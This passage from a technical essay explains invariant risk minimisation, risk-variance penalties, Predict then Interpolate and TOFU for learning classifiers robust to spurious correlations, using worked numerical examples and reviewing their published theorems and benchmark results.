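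The outer level minimises total risk. The inner level requires the same $w$ to be the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each environment separately. With cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs the share of examples with label 1 among those with the same features, so these shares must be equal across environments. This holds for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$.

This argument depends on the loss. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which an unstable feature equals the label in 90%, 80% and 70% of the examples in three training environments. With the 0–1 loss, predicting that the label equals this feature is the best rule in all three, so it satisfies the constraint. Its average accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for the stable feature. In a test environment where the unstable feature equals the label in only 20% of examples, the classifier's accuracy is also 20%. With cross-entropy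 or squared error, using the feature would have violated the constraint, because the best probabilities differ between the environments.

The two-level problem is hard to solve, since each candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between those best classifiers. In a simple regression example, that penalty jumped abruptly at the invariant solution and shrank towards zero as the weight on the unstable feature grew. Their practical version instead fixes $w$ at the number 1 and measures whether changing it slightly would lower the risk:

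$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{d R_e(w \cdot \Phi)}{dw} \right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Consider this penalty for a classifier that uses only $x_2$ and always assigns probability $c$ to the label $x_2$ indicates. If $p_e$ is how often $x_2$ is right in environment $e$, the derivative is $\ln\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot (c - p_e)$, which is zero when $c = p_e$. With $c = 0.95$, the best value for the pooled data, the classifier is underconfident in $E_1$ and overconfident in $E_2$, and the squared derivatives add up to 0.043. For a classifier that uses only $x_1$ with $c = 0.8$, both derivatives are zero.

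The total cross-entropy over the two environments is 0.40 for the $x_2$ classifier and 1.00 for the $x_1$ classifier. With the penalty added at $\lambda = 1$, the $x_2$ classifier still has a much lower loss. The $x_1$ classifier has the lower penalised loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 14, so the result depends on the choice of $\lambda$.

The practical version of IRM worked well on the original Colored MNIST. Its accuracy was 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where the link between colour and label reverses, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment, and label noise limits any invariant classifier to 75%. Bao and colleagues found that IRM fell to about the level of ERM on their tasks when they had no test-environment data for tuning.

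In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, the variance of the risks across environments. In the two-feature example, a classifier that follows $x_2$ has error rates of 0 and 0.1, so the variance is 0.0025. One that follows $x_1$ has an error rate of 0.2 in both environments, so the variance is zero. If we minimise the average error plus $\lambda$ times the variance, $\lambda$ must exceed 60 before we choose the classifier that follows $x_1$.

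Requiring equal risks is stricter than requiring the same prediction rule everywhere. If one hospital records diagnoses less carefully than another, even the ideal classifier has a higher risk there and so incurs the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about invariant causal prediction, which compares error distributions, and they designed IRM to tolerate environments with different amounts of noise.

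### Where the penalties fail

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* argues that the practical penalty can miss true invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a non-invariant predictor could satisfy both parts of the objective.

A variant of the two-feature example shows how this can happen. Let $x_1$ equal the label 90% of the time instead of 80%, code the labels and features as $-1$ and $1$, and use squared error. The best predictor based on $x_1$ alone outputs $0.8\,x_1$ and has a risk of 0.36 in every environment. Now consider a predictor with these outputs:

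- 0.956 in the direction of both features when they agree;
- 0.294 in the direction of $x_1$ when they conflict.

This predictor uses $x_2$, but its penalty is zero in both $E_1$ and $E_2$. Its outputs are slightly too small where the features agree and too large where they conflict, and the two errors cancel in the single derivative that the penalty measures. Its risks in those two environments are 0.17 and 0.24, so its objective value is lower than the invariant predictor's however large $\lambda$ is. In the test environment, where $x_2$ is right 10% of the time, its risk is 0.76.

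Adding environments that differ only in how often $x_2$ is right would not help, because the cancellation occurs at every rate. The damage is limited in this case, because the predictor still has the same sign as $x_1$ and would give the same answers. Symmetric solutions of this kind exist only if $x_1$ is right more than about 85% of the time, so the original example, where it is right 80% of the time, has none.

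In other cases the number of environments matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with two kinds of Gaussian features. The stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the means of the $d_e$ unstable features change with the environment. The input is a linear mixture of all the features, and there is unlimited data from each environment.

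They prove that IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features even has a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

Unstable features can look stable in combination because their changes can cancel out. Suppose two unstable features both have variance 1. For label 1, their means are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another, with the signs reversed for the opposite label. Their sum has a mean of 4 for label 1 in both environments, so it looks stable. A third environment with means of 1 and 1 would reveal the instability, because the sum's mean would drop to 2. Each environment adds one equation that a combination of unstable features must satisfy to look stable, and with more equations than features there is generally no solution.

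An earlier result for linear models, by Arjovsky and colleagues, is also demanding. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, the result requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments. For $d = 20$, that means more than 12 if $r = 10$ and more than 39 if $r = 1$. They call this pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two may have been enough because Colored MNIST has a single unstable feature, the colour. A collection of photographs probably has far more unstable features than there are environments available.

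Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for non-linear models. There is a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and almost coincides with the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. On test environments far enough from the training ones, it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM, and if the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. They extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including the variance of risks.

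Having many environments does not help if they all differ in the same way. Kühne and colleagues give an example in which $y$ is random noise, $x_1$ is $y$ plus noise and $x_2$ is noise alone. Each environment adds the same shift to both features. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ removes the shift, so predicting $(x_1 - x_2)/3$ has a mean squared error of 2/3 in every training environment, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. This predictor satisfies the IRM criterion, and its risks and error distributions are equal across environments. However, if a later environment replaces $x_1$ with unrelated noise, the predictor's error rises above 1. To detect this in advance, we would need a training environment that changes one feature without the other.

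Bao and colleagues raise a different objection, about what the network can represent. If a representation outputs the label itself, the best classifier on top of it copies that output in every environment. The representation therefore meets the definition of invariance, even if the network computes the label from the background of the photograph.

Large networks can usually fit the training labels almost perfectly, if necessary by memorising the exceptions. The risk in every training environment is then close to zero, and so are the variance of the risks and the derivatives in the IRM penalty. The penalties therefore lose their effect on the networks that people use most often. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when a perfect classifier exists, zero training error is a reasonable goal for invariance as well, but that reaching invariance this way would take data from a great many environments.

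### When the invariant classifier is not the best one

Even a method that reliably finds the invariant features could be the wrong choice. Kühne and colleagues study this possibility through prediction-intervention games, in which one player publishes a prediction rule and another reacts by changing some of the features. In their example, an insurer sets premiums by a car's safety features and colour. A customer can lower the premium by adding safety features or choosing another colour, but only adding safety features also lowers the risk of a claim.

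A cautious insurer could use only the causes of the outcome to predict it. Kühne and colleagues prove that a larger set, the stable blanket, is never worse in any environment. The stable blanket adds the effects of the outcome that nobody can manipulate, directly or through other variables, and the other causes of those effects. Müller and colleagues also argue for keeping such effects. A noisy measurement of the label, for example, is worth using if the measuring device works the same way everywhere.

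The stable blanket can still perform worse than a classifier that is not invariant. In one example by Kühne and colleagues, the label is a fair coin toss and the two features are a switch and a reading. The switch can depend on the label differently in each environment. The reading equals the label when the switch is off and is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ when it is on.

The stable blanket is empty here, so the invariant classifier always outputs 50% and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A classifier that uses both features has an error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, or 0.09 if $p = 0.1$, so its worst-case risk is also lower. The invariance criterion rejects the two features because the probability of the label given them varies between environments, but they still predict the label accurately in every environment.

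Kühne and colleagues also prove that the stable blanket has the lowest possible worst-case risk under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that for every possible environment there is another in which the stable blanket has the same distribution, and the manipulable features and their effects add no information about the label beyond what the stable blanket provides.

In the two-feature example, this means that an environment where $x_2$ is pure noise must be possible. Relying on $x_1$ alone is then the safest choice. If we knew that $x_2$ would always equal the label at least 90% of the time, ignoring it would lower the guaranteed accuracy from 90% to 80%, and group DRO over the environments would have been the right choice. We cannot tell from $E_1$ and $E_2$ which of these is true, because it depends on unseen environments.

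An experiment on a real physical system gives some evidence that searching for invariant sets works. Kühne and colleagues used a tunnel with a controllable light source and several light sensors, and let the second player choose among up to 49 settings that affected two of the sensors. From three training environments, their procedure found exactly one subset of variables that was both invariant and predictive, which consisted of the colour settings of the light source and two sensors that the second player could not affect. When the second player had many settings to choose from, a predictor that used every variable had the highest error.

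The procedure did not need a causal diagram, which helped because the diagram suggested by the published information on the tunnel appears to have been incomplete. However, testing every subset was feasible because the tunnel has only a handful of variables, each with a known meaning. Kühne and colleagues also acknowledge that, even with unlimited data, a set that is invariant across the training environments may not be invariant in new ones.

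## Exposing unstable features by testing one environment's classifier on another

Group DRO finds the stable classifier in the two-feature example if one group contains the examples where $x_2$ equals the label and another contains the rest. We can form these groups without recording $x_2$. A classifier trained on $E_1$ uses $x_2$ to predict the label, so its mistakes on $E_2$ are exactly the examples where $x_2$ differs from the label.

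Predict then Interpolate (PI) turns this observation into a general method. Bao and colleagues first find the unstable features and then train a robust classifier, whereas IRM requires a single representation that suits every environment.

### The three stages

1. For each environment $E_i$, train a classifier $f_i$ on that environment alone.
2. For each ordered pair of environments, run $f_i$ on $E_j$ and split $E_j$ into the examples that $f_i$ gets right, $E_j^{i\checkmark}$, and those it gets wrong, $E_j^{i\times}$.
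3. Train a final classifier $f$ to minimise the worst-case risk over all the sets from stage 2:

$$\min_f \; \max_{i \neq j} \; \max\left\{ R(f; E_j^{i\checkmark}),\; R(f; E_j^{i\times}) \right\}$$

Two environments give four sets, and $n$ environments give $2n(n-1)$, so five give 40. The "interpolate" in the name refers to mixtures of these sets, and no mixture can have a higher risk than the worst set.

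The classifiers $f_i$ only serve to form the groups, so their reliance on unstable features does no harm and even helps. It also matters little if $f_i$ memorises its training examples, because $E_j$ contains none of them.

In stage 3, Bao and colleagues draw a batch from every set at each step and update the classifier on the batch with the highest loss. On Colored MNIST, PI took about 12 minutes in total, compared with 3 minutes for ERM and 17 for group DRO over combinations of environment and label.

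They also suggest two extensions for future work. For regression, a threshold on the squared error could separate right from wrong predictions. One could also treat the new sets as environments and repeat the first two stages to refine the groups.

### The two-feature example

In $E_1$, the feature $x_2$ always equals the label, so $f_1$ ignores $x_1$ and answers $x_2$. Running $f_1$ on $E_2$ gives a correct set with 90% of the examples and a set of mistakes with the other 10%. The oracle distribution takes half its weight from each:

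| Which features equal the label | $f_1$ right on $E_2$ | $f_1$ wrong on $E_2$ | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only $x_1$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The correlation between $x_2$ and the label is $+1$ in the correct set, $-1$ in the mistakes and zero in the equal mixture, where $x_1$ still equals the label 80% of the time. Minimising the worst-case risk selects $x_1$, which is 80% accurate on both sets, over $x_2$, which is 0% accurate on the mistakes.

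Bao and colleagues prove that this also holds for cross-entropy loss, but there is a shorter argument by symmetry. Flipping $x_2$ turns one set into the other, so modifying any classifier to flip $x_2$ before predicting swaps its risks on the two sets. Averaging the probabilities of the original and modified classifiers gives a classifier that ignores $x_2$. Because cross-entropy is convex, the averaged classifier's risk on either set is at most the mean of the original's two risks, and so at most the higher one.

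The method also runs $f_2$ on $E_1$. When the features conflict, $f_2$ gives a probability of 69% to the label indicated by $x_2$, so it always predicts that label. It therefore makes no mistakes on $E_1$, and the correct set is all of $E_1$. This set has the same make-up as the correct set from $E_2$, so it does not change the solution.

### Why the correlation changes sign

To generalise from the example, Bao and colleagues first describe how the split changes the distribution of the data. Their Proposition 1 assumes that $f_i$ has learned the true conditional probability $P_i(y \mid x_1, x_2)$ of each label in $E_i$. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that $f_i$ gives to an example's own label, $\alpha$ the accuracy of $f_i$ on $E_j$, and $P_j$ the distribution of $E_j$. With two labels, the two parts of $E_j$ then have the distributions

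$$P_j^{i\checkmark} = \frac{\pi_i}{\alpha}\,P_j \qquad\qquad P_j^{i\times} = \frac{1-\pi_i}{1-\alpha}\,P_j$$

Mixing them with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ recovers $P_j$. The split reweights each example in $E_j$ by how probable its label would be in $E_i$.

These formulas show why the test has to use another environment. On new data from $E_i$, the mistakes would have the same weight, $P_i(x_1,x_2)\,P_i(1 \mid x_1,x_2)\,P_i(0 \mid x_1,x_2)$, for both labels. Each input among the mistakes would then be equally likely to have either label, so no feature would correlate with the label. Some methods collect a classifier's mistakes without using environments, so they need a different justification.

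Theorem 1 concerns the sign of the correlation. It applies to two labels and makes these further assumptions:

- Both labels are equally common in every distribution involved, including the sets of mistakes.
- The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given the label.
- For each value of $x_2$, the sum $P(x_2 \mid y=0) + P(x_2 \mid y=1)$ is the same in both environments. With equally common labels, this means that $x_2$ takes each value equally often in both.
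- The covariance between $x_2$ and the label is higher in $E_i$ than in $E_j$.

Under these conditions, the covariance is negative among the mistakes that $f_i$ makes on $E_j$ and positive among those that $f_j$ makes on $E_i$.

The proof is short if $x_2$ is 0 or 1. Let $a_i$ be the probability that $x_2 = 1$ given label 1 in $E_i$, and $b_i$ the same probability given label 0. If the labels are equally common, the covariance is $(a_i - b_i)/4$, so the assumptions become $a_i - b_i > a_j - b_j$ and $a_i + b_i = a_j + b_j$. Adding the equation to the inequality gives $a_i > a_j$, and subtracting it gives $b_i < b_j$.

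Now consider the mistakes of $f_i$ on $E_j$ that have $x_2 = 1$ and some fixed value of $x_1$. Independence lets us factor the probabilities, and everything that involves $x_1$ cancels because its relation to the label is the same in both environments. The ratio of label 1 to label 0 among these mistakes is

$$a_j b_i : a_i b_j$$

The left side is smaller, so label 0 is more common when $x_2 = 1$, and the covariance is negative. Swapping the environments reverses the ratio. In the published proof, environment $j$ appears on both sides of the corresponding inequality, which would make them equal. This looks like a misprint, and the argument works with the right indices.

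In the two-feature example, $a_1 = 1$, $b_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 0.1$. The ratio for the mistakes of $f_1$ on $E_2$ is $0 : 0.1$, so all of these mistakes with $x_2 = 1$ have label 0.

When some sets have a positive covariance and others a negative one, some mixture of them has zero covariance, because the covariance of a mixture is the weighted average of the sets' covariances if the labels are equally common. That mixture is an oracle distribution. Its weights are unknown in practice, but stage 3 does not need them, because the risk on any mixture is at most the worst-case risk over the sets. By minimising this worst-case risk, PI minimises an upper bound on the risk under the oracle distribution.

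The theorem also covers features whose correlation is negative in both environments. Their correlation changes sign among the mistakes that $f_j$ makes on $E_i$. For more than two labels, Bao and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

The split fails to produce two sets in two degenerate cases:

- **All predictions are wrong ($\alpha = 0$).** This happens if $x_2$ always equals the label in one environment and never in the other. The environments then have opposite correlations already, and mixing them directly gives an oracle distribution.
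- **All predictions are right ($\alpha = 1$).** Bao and colleagues take this to mean that the conditional probabilities are the same in both environments, and infer that $f_i$ already ignores $x_2$.

The inference in the second case depends on the assumption behind Proposition 1. If $f_2$ always predicts the label it gives the highest probability, it makes no mistakes on $E_1$, even though its predictions always follow $x_2$.

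Bao and colleagues concede that the independence assumption may be too restrictive in practice. Their Theorem 2 drops it, along with the assumption about how often $x_2$ takes each value. The theorem gives an upper bound on the covariance among the mistakes for $E_j$ and a lower bound for $E_i$, but no longer gives the covariance's sign.

The fractions in the published bound appear to be upside down. Working through the proof again with Proposition 1 gives

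$$\mathrm{Cov}_j^{i\times} < \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}_j^{i\checkmark}}{1-\alpha}$$

where each term is the covariance between $x_2$ and the label in the distribution with the same indices. Replacing $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ with $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ would turn this into an equality, so the bound only restates the premise that $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is larger. For the mistakes of $f_1$ on $E_2$, it gives $(0.25 - 0.9 \times 0.25)/0.1 = 0.25$, which is the highest covariance two yes-or-no variables can have. Without the assumptions of Theorem 1, there is therefore no useful guarantee that the correlation changes sign.

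### Sampled predictions and likeliest labels

The proofs treat the prediction of $f_i$ as a random draw, so if $f_i$ gives a label a probability of 69%, it predicts that label 69% of the time. In practice, a classifier always outputs its most likely label. Bao and colleagues evidently did this in their experiments too, since a classifier they trained on photographs of men labelled every woman in CelebA as dark-haired.

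The difference matters even in the two-feature example. The following calculations are not in the paper. When both features agree, $f_2$ gives the label they indicate a probability of $36/37$, or 97.3%. When they conflict, it gives the label indicated by $x_2$ a probability of $9/13$, or 69.2%. In $E_1$ the features agree in 80% of examples and $x_2$ is always right, so with sampled predictions the error rate of $f_2$ on $E_1$ is

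$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{37} + 0.2 \times \frac{4}{13} \approx 0.022 + 0.062 \approx 0.083$$

Most of these errors come from examples where $x_1$ is wrong, because $f_2$ also uses $x_1$. The feature $x_1$ equals the label in only 26% of them. Stage 3 now has to deal with four different sets:

| Set | $x_2$ equals the label | $x_1$ equals the label |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ right on $E_2$ | 100% | 80% |
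| $f_1$ wrong on $E_2$ | 0% | 80% |
| $f_2$ right on $E_1$ | 100% | 85% |
| $f_2$ wrong on $E_1$ | 100% | 26% |

Following $x_1$ now scores only 26% on the worst set, and following $x_2$ still scores 0%. The best rule gives the shared answer when the features agree and follows $x_1$ with some probability $q$ when they conflict. Its accuracy is $0.8q$ on the mistakes from $E_2$ and $1 - 0.74q$ on those from $E_1$. The two are equal at $q \approx 0.65$, where both are about 52%, and no other rule has a higher worst-group accuracy.

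This rule is barely better than chance, and it still follows $x_2$ in about 35% of conflicts. In the test environment, where $x_2$ is right 10% of the time, its accuracy would be about 55%, compared with 80% for $x_1$.

With cross-entropy loss, the best classifier is almost as uncertain. When the features agree, it gives their shared label a probability of about 57%, and when they disagree, it gives the label indicated by $x_1$ about 52%. Its most likely label is therefore the one $x_1$ indicates, but a little sampling noise could reverse that.

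Theorem 1 still holds here, and an oracle distribution exists. But as Bao and colleagues remark after their example, PI optimises only an upper bound on the oracle risk. If the worst case is not the oracle distribution, the final classifier may still use the unstable feature. In this calculation, the worst case is a roughly equal mixture of the two sets of mistakes, in which $x_1$ equals the label only about 52% of the time.

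Selecting mistakes weakens every feature that the classifier used, including the stable ones, so even making $x_2$ uncorrelated with the label is not enough. In an exactly equal mixture of the two sets of mistakes, $x_2$ is right half the time, so the mixture meets the definition of an oracle distribution, but $x_1$ is right only 53% of the time.

Predicting the most likely label avoids this problem in the two-feature example, but only because both classifiers follow $x_2$. Suppose instead that $x_1$ equals the label 90% of the time, and $x_2$ equals it 80% of the time in $E_1$ and 70% in $E_2$. Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ then follow $x_1$, so their mistakes are the examples where $x_1$ is wrong. Following $x_1$ is 100% accurate on each set of correct predictions and 0% accurate on each set of mistakes, while following $x_2$ is 80% accurate on both sets from $E_1$ and 70% accurate on both sets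 from $E_2$.

PI would therefore select the unstable feature, while ERM would select the stable one. In a test environment where $x_2$ is right 10% of the time, PI would be 10% accurate and ERM 90%. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which assumes sampled predictions. PI seems suitable only when the classifiers from stage 1 rely mainly on unstable features, which is worth checking before stage 3.

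### Mistakes from wrongly recorded labels

A classifier can also appear to make a mistake because the recorded label is wrong. Bao and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their analysis leaves out label noise, but note that their method did well on Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong. However, they introduce these errors before choosing the colour, so the colour follows the recorded label even when it is wrong.

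Errors in recording labels occur after the features are generated and have a different effect. Suppose annotators record the wrong label for 10% of the examples in $E_1$ and $E_2$. Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ still follow $x_2$. Half of the mistakes on $E_2$ are now recording errors, and $x_1$ matches the recorded label in only 50% of all mistakes there.

In $E_1$, every mistake is a recording error. In these mistakes, $x_2$ always disagrees with the recorded label, and $x_1$ matches the label only 20% of the time. The accuracies of any rule on the two sets from $E_1$ then add up to 100%, so no rule can score more than 50% on both, and an error rate of 10% is enough to leave stage 3 with nothing to learn.

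Group DRO is sensitive to label noise even when people annotate the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% with 30% noise. PI is probably more sensitive, because its second stage puts mislabelled examples in their own group.

### Experiments with an added feature

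Bao and colleagues first tested PI on Colored MNIST with ten labels and on the three beer review tasks. They measured the spurious feature's correlation with the label in both environments and in the two sets that $f_1$ makes from $E_2$:

| Task | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $f_1$ right on $E_2$ | $f_1$ wrong on $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Beer look | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.80 |
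| Beer aroma | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.93 |
| Beer palate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.92 |

The correlation is positive in both environments and negative among the mistakes, as the theorem predicts. The figure for Colored MNIST is small in magnitude because it is close to the lowest value possible. With ten colours, images whose colour never matches their label and is otherwise random have a correlation of $-1/9$, or about $-0.11$. An oracle distribution for Colored MNIST would have to take about nine tenths of its weight from the mistakes.

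For the beer reviews, the correlations among the mistakes do not reach $-1$. In the look task, the token still agrees with the label in about 10% of them, so something other than the token must have caused some of $f_1$'s mistakes.

The next table gives test accuracy when the validation data come from the training environments. Regret minimisation (RGM) holds out one environment at a time and penalises the gap between a predictor trained without it and one trained with it. The oracle model applies group DRO to combinations of spurious feature and label.

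| Task | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | RGM | PI | Oracle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 14.3 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| Beer look | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Beer aroma | 52.0 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| Beer palate | 46.7 | 46.4 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 61.5 | 66.3 |

On average, PI scores 20.1 points above the best of the four other methods on each task and 3.1 points below the oracle model. Its advantage is much larger on Colored MNIST than on the reviews, where guessing already gives 50%. All methods used the same architecture. IRM and RGM had 21 times as many settings to search, so a lack of tuning does not explain their results.

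Bao and colleagues also masked each word of one beer review in turn to see which affected the prediction. Only PI and the oracle model ignored the artificial token. IRM and RGM gave more weight than ERM to relevant words such as "tiny", but still relied heavily on the token.

The tasks largely meet PI's assumptions by construction, so these results show that PI works when those assumptions hold. The beer labels are balanced, and the token depends on the review only through its label. The spurious feature is also strong, so the stage 1 classifiers rely on it. Results could differ where the stable feature dominates.

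### Results on CelebA and ASK2ME

CelebA and ASK2ME are harder tests because nobody designed their correlations. To form groups for validation, Bao and colleagues used only the label and the attribute that separates the environments, which is gender in CelebA and breast cancer in ASK2ME. They then measured how well the classifiers coped with attributes that had played no part in training. For each attribute they took the worst-group accuracy over its combinations with the label, and averaged the results:

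| Data set | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | RGM | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 39 attributes | 60.06 | 84.25 | 78.51 | 82.52 | 87.04 |
| ASK2ME, 17 attributes | 54.80 | 67.34 | 57.86 | 60.81 | 74.15 |

PI has the highest average on both, but a single attribute accounts for most of its lead over group DRO on CelebA. When people are grouped by whether they have a goatee, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and PI has 91.63%. This difference accounts for 2.35 of the 2.79 points by which PI leads on average. Over the other 38 attributes, the lead averages about 0.45 points.

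Counting attributes gives a less favourable picture, since PI does worse than group DRO on 23 of the 39, better on 15 and equally well on one. Most of the losses are smaller than one point. The largest are on these attributes:

| CelebA attribute | Group DRO | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Five o'clock shadow | 90.00 | 83.33 |
| Brown hair | 64.37 | 59.77 |
| Receding hairline | 90.98 | 87.96 |

Brown hair is an odd test for a classifier that separates blond from dark hair, because the attribute overlaps with the label. A photograph that annotators marked as both blond and brown is ambiguous, so a low score on such photographs does not necessarily mean that the classifier relies on a spurious feature. IRM scored 78.16% on this attribute and RGM scored 72.41%.

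Some of the groups are also too small for precise comparisons. For hats, the scores of all five methods are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that the worst group has only 13 test images. PI scored 53.85% and group DRO 46.15%, so the difference is probably a single image.

The gains on ASK2ME are spread more widely. PI does better than group DRO on 13 of the 17 attributes, equally well on kidney and hepatobiliary cancer, and worse on polyp syndrome (69.23% compared with 77.29%) and ovarian cancer (73.47% compared with 77.20%). Without neoplasia and prostate cancer, where PI gains most, its average lead on the other 15 attributes is still about 3.4 points. However, some of these groups are also tiny. Judging by the scores, the worst group for kidney cancer may contain only six abstracts.

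### When the split only separates the labels

The theorem requires the labels to be equally common, which is far from true in CelebA. So few of the men have blond hair that the classifier trained on them predicts dark hair for every woman. Splitting the women by whether its prediction is correct therefore just separates the dark-haired women from the blond women. Group DRO over combinations of gender and hair colour already uses these two groups.

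Each of these sets has only one label, and no mixture of them can remove a spurious correlation. For instance, if blond women wear lipstick more often than dark-haired women, changing the proportions of the two sets doesn't change how often either group wears it. PI can differ from group DRO only because it divides the men by whether the classifier trained on women classifies them correctly, rather than by hair colour.

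*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) gives two conditions that groups must meet before a method can learn invariance from them. No spurious correlation can stay the same across the groups, since a classifier could still depend on it, and the labels must be balanced across the groups. Two groups with one label each are as unbalanced as possible. Group DRO tolerates such groups better than methods that search for invariance, since the groups in Waterbirds also have one label each, although those groups are split by background as well.

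The classifier trained on women split the men more usefully, into sets with clearly different correlations. Bao and colleagues found that PI created sets with opposite correlations for 22 of 38 attributes on CelebA and 13 of 15 on ASK2ME. For the remaining 16 attributes on CelebA, mixing the sets may not remove the correlation, which would make stage 3 less effective at stopping the classifier from using those attributes.

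## Clustering a new task's data by unstable features learned elsewhere

PI needs data from at least two environments for a task, but a new task often comes with a single labelled dataset. In data from $E_2$ alone, $x_1$ matches the label 80% of the time and $x_2$ 90% of the time, and nothing in that data shows that $x_2$ is less reliable across environments.

Transfer of Unstable Features (TOFU), a 2022 method by Bao and colleagues, takes the missing information from a related task. This source task has data from several environments, while the target task has only inputs and labels. The two tasks have different labels, but the same unstable feature affects both. For example, a research group might have pneumonia X-rays sorted by hospital and an unsorted collection for another lung disease. It could learn from the sorted X-rays how hospital markers differ, then use this to group the unsorted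 ones.

The method works only if the two tasks share a bias. Bao and colleagues note that gender bias occurs in relation extraction, abusive language detection and sentiment analysis, and that several object recognition collections have the same geographical bias. Bao's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Robust Algorithms for Practical Machine Learning*, places TOFU between PI and a method for data sets that have neither environments nor a related task.

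### Why a stable source classifier is not enough

A more obvious approach is to train a stable classifier on the source task with PI and carry over its representation, the output of its inner layers, to the target. Bao and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- Reuse keeps the source representation fixed and trains only a new final layer on the target data.
- Fine-tuning starts from the source representation and adjusts all of it on the target data.
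- Joint training fits one representation to both tasks at once, minimising the worst-case risk on the source and the average risk on the target.

They tested all three on a version of Colored MNIST with five labels and five colours. The ODD task is to tell apart the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the EVEN task is to tell apart 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. As in the original, the colour matches the label in only 10% of the test images.

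In the transfer from ODD to EVEN, TOFU reached 69.1% test accuracy, compared with 14.4% for reuse, 11.2% for fine-tuning and 11.6% for joint training. Guessing among five labels would give 20% and following the colour would give 10%, so the other three classifiers had learned little besides colour.

The likely reason is that PI constrains the source classifier's predictions, not everything its inner layers compute. Suppose a stable classifier's representation includes both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its final layer gives them log-odds weights of 1.39 and 0. If we reuse this representation and train a new final layer on target data that resemble $E_2$, that layer gives $x_2$ a weight of 2.20, so the new classifier follows $x_2$ whenever the features conflict.

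The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since it comes from failed transfers and not from measuring how much colour the representation contains. One result makes it more convincing, because the source classifier was stable but its representation did not make the target classifier stable. When Bao and colleagues used the digits 0 and 1 as the source and 6, 7 and 8 as the target, the reused network scored 72.0% on the source test but 34.7% on the target, where guessing gives 33%.

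Giving the representation the same distribution in every source environment can also leave unstable features in it. Suppose the environments in CelebA are younger and older people, with the same share of men in each. A representation that hides age can encode gender, which helps to predict hair colour. But a classifier's mistakes could still expose gender, because the correlation between gender and blond hair may differ between the age groups.

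### Learning to represent the unstable feature

TOFU instead transfers a representation of the unstable feature itself. It learns this representation, $f_Z$, from the source task in three steps:

- **S.1.** Train a classifier $f_i$ on each source environment $E_i$.
- **S.2.** Run $f_i$ on every other environment $E_j$ and separate its correct predictions from its mistakes.
- **S.3.** Train a new network $f_Z$ that places examples with the same label close together if they come from the same set, and far apart if one comes from the correct predictions and the other from the mistakes.

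The first two steps are the same as in PI and rely on the same idea, that the examples a classifier gets wrong in another environment tend to be those where the unstable feature points to the wrong label. With many source environments, the classifiers in S.1 can share most of their layers to save computation.

For S.3, Bao and colleagues use a triplet loss, which compares the distances between three items. Here the items are three batches from $E_j$ that all have the same label. Two of them, $X_1^\checkmark$ and $X_2^\checkmark$, contain correct predictions, and $X_3^\times$ contains mistakes. If $\bar f_Z(X)$ is the average representation of a batch, the loss is

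$$L_Z = \max\left\{0,\; \|\bar f_Z(X_1^\checkmark) - \bar f_Z(X_2^\checkmark)\|^2 - \|\bar f_Z(X_1^\checkmark) - \bar f_Z(X_3^\times)\|^2 + \delta \right\}$$

The margin $\delta$ is 0.3 in all the experiments. Averaging matters because a single correctly predicted example may have an unstable feature value that is atypical of its set, whereas the average over a large batch reflects the typical value.

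Suppose the representation is a single number. Before learning, the batch means might be 0.6 and 0.5 for the correct predictions and 0.55 for the mistakes. The loss is then

$$(0.6-0.5)^2 - (0.6-0.55)^2 + 0.3 = 0.01 - 0.0025 + 0.3 = 0.3075$$

To reduce it, training has to move the mistakes away from the correct predictions. If the means later become 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, the sum is

$$(0.9-0.85)^2 - (0.9-0.2)^2 + 0.3 = 0.0025 - 0.49 + 0.3 = -0.1875$$

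This is below zero, so the loss is 0 and these batches no longer change the network.

### Clustering the target data

Two steps remain, and they use only the target data and $f_Z$:

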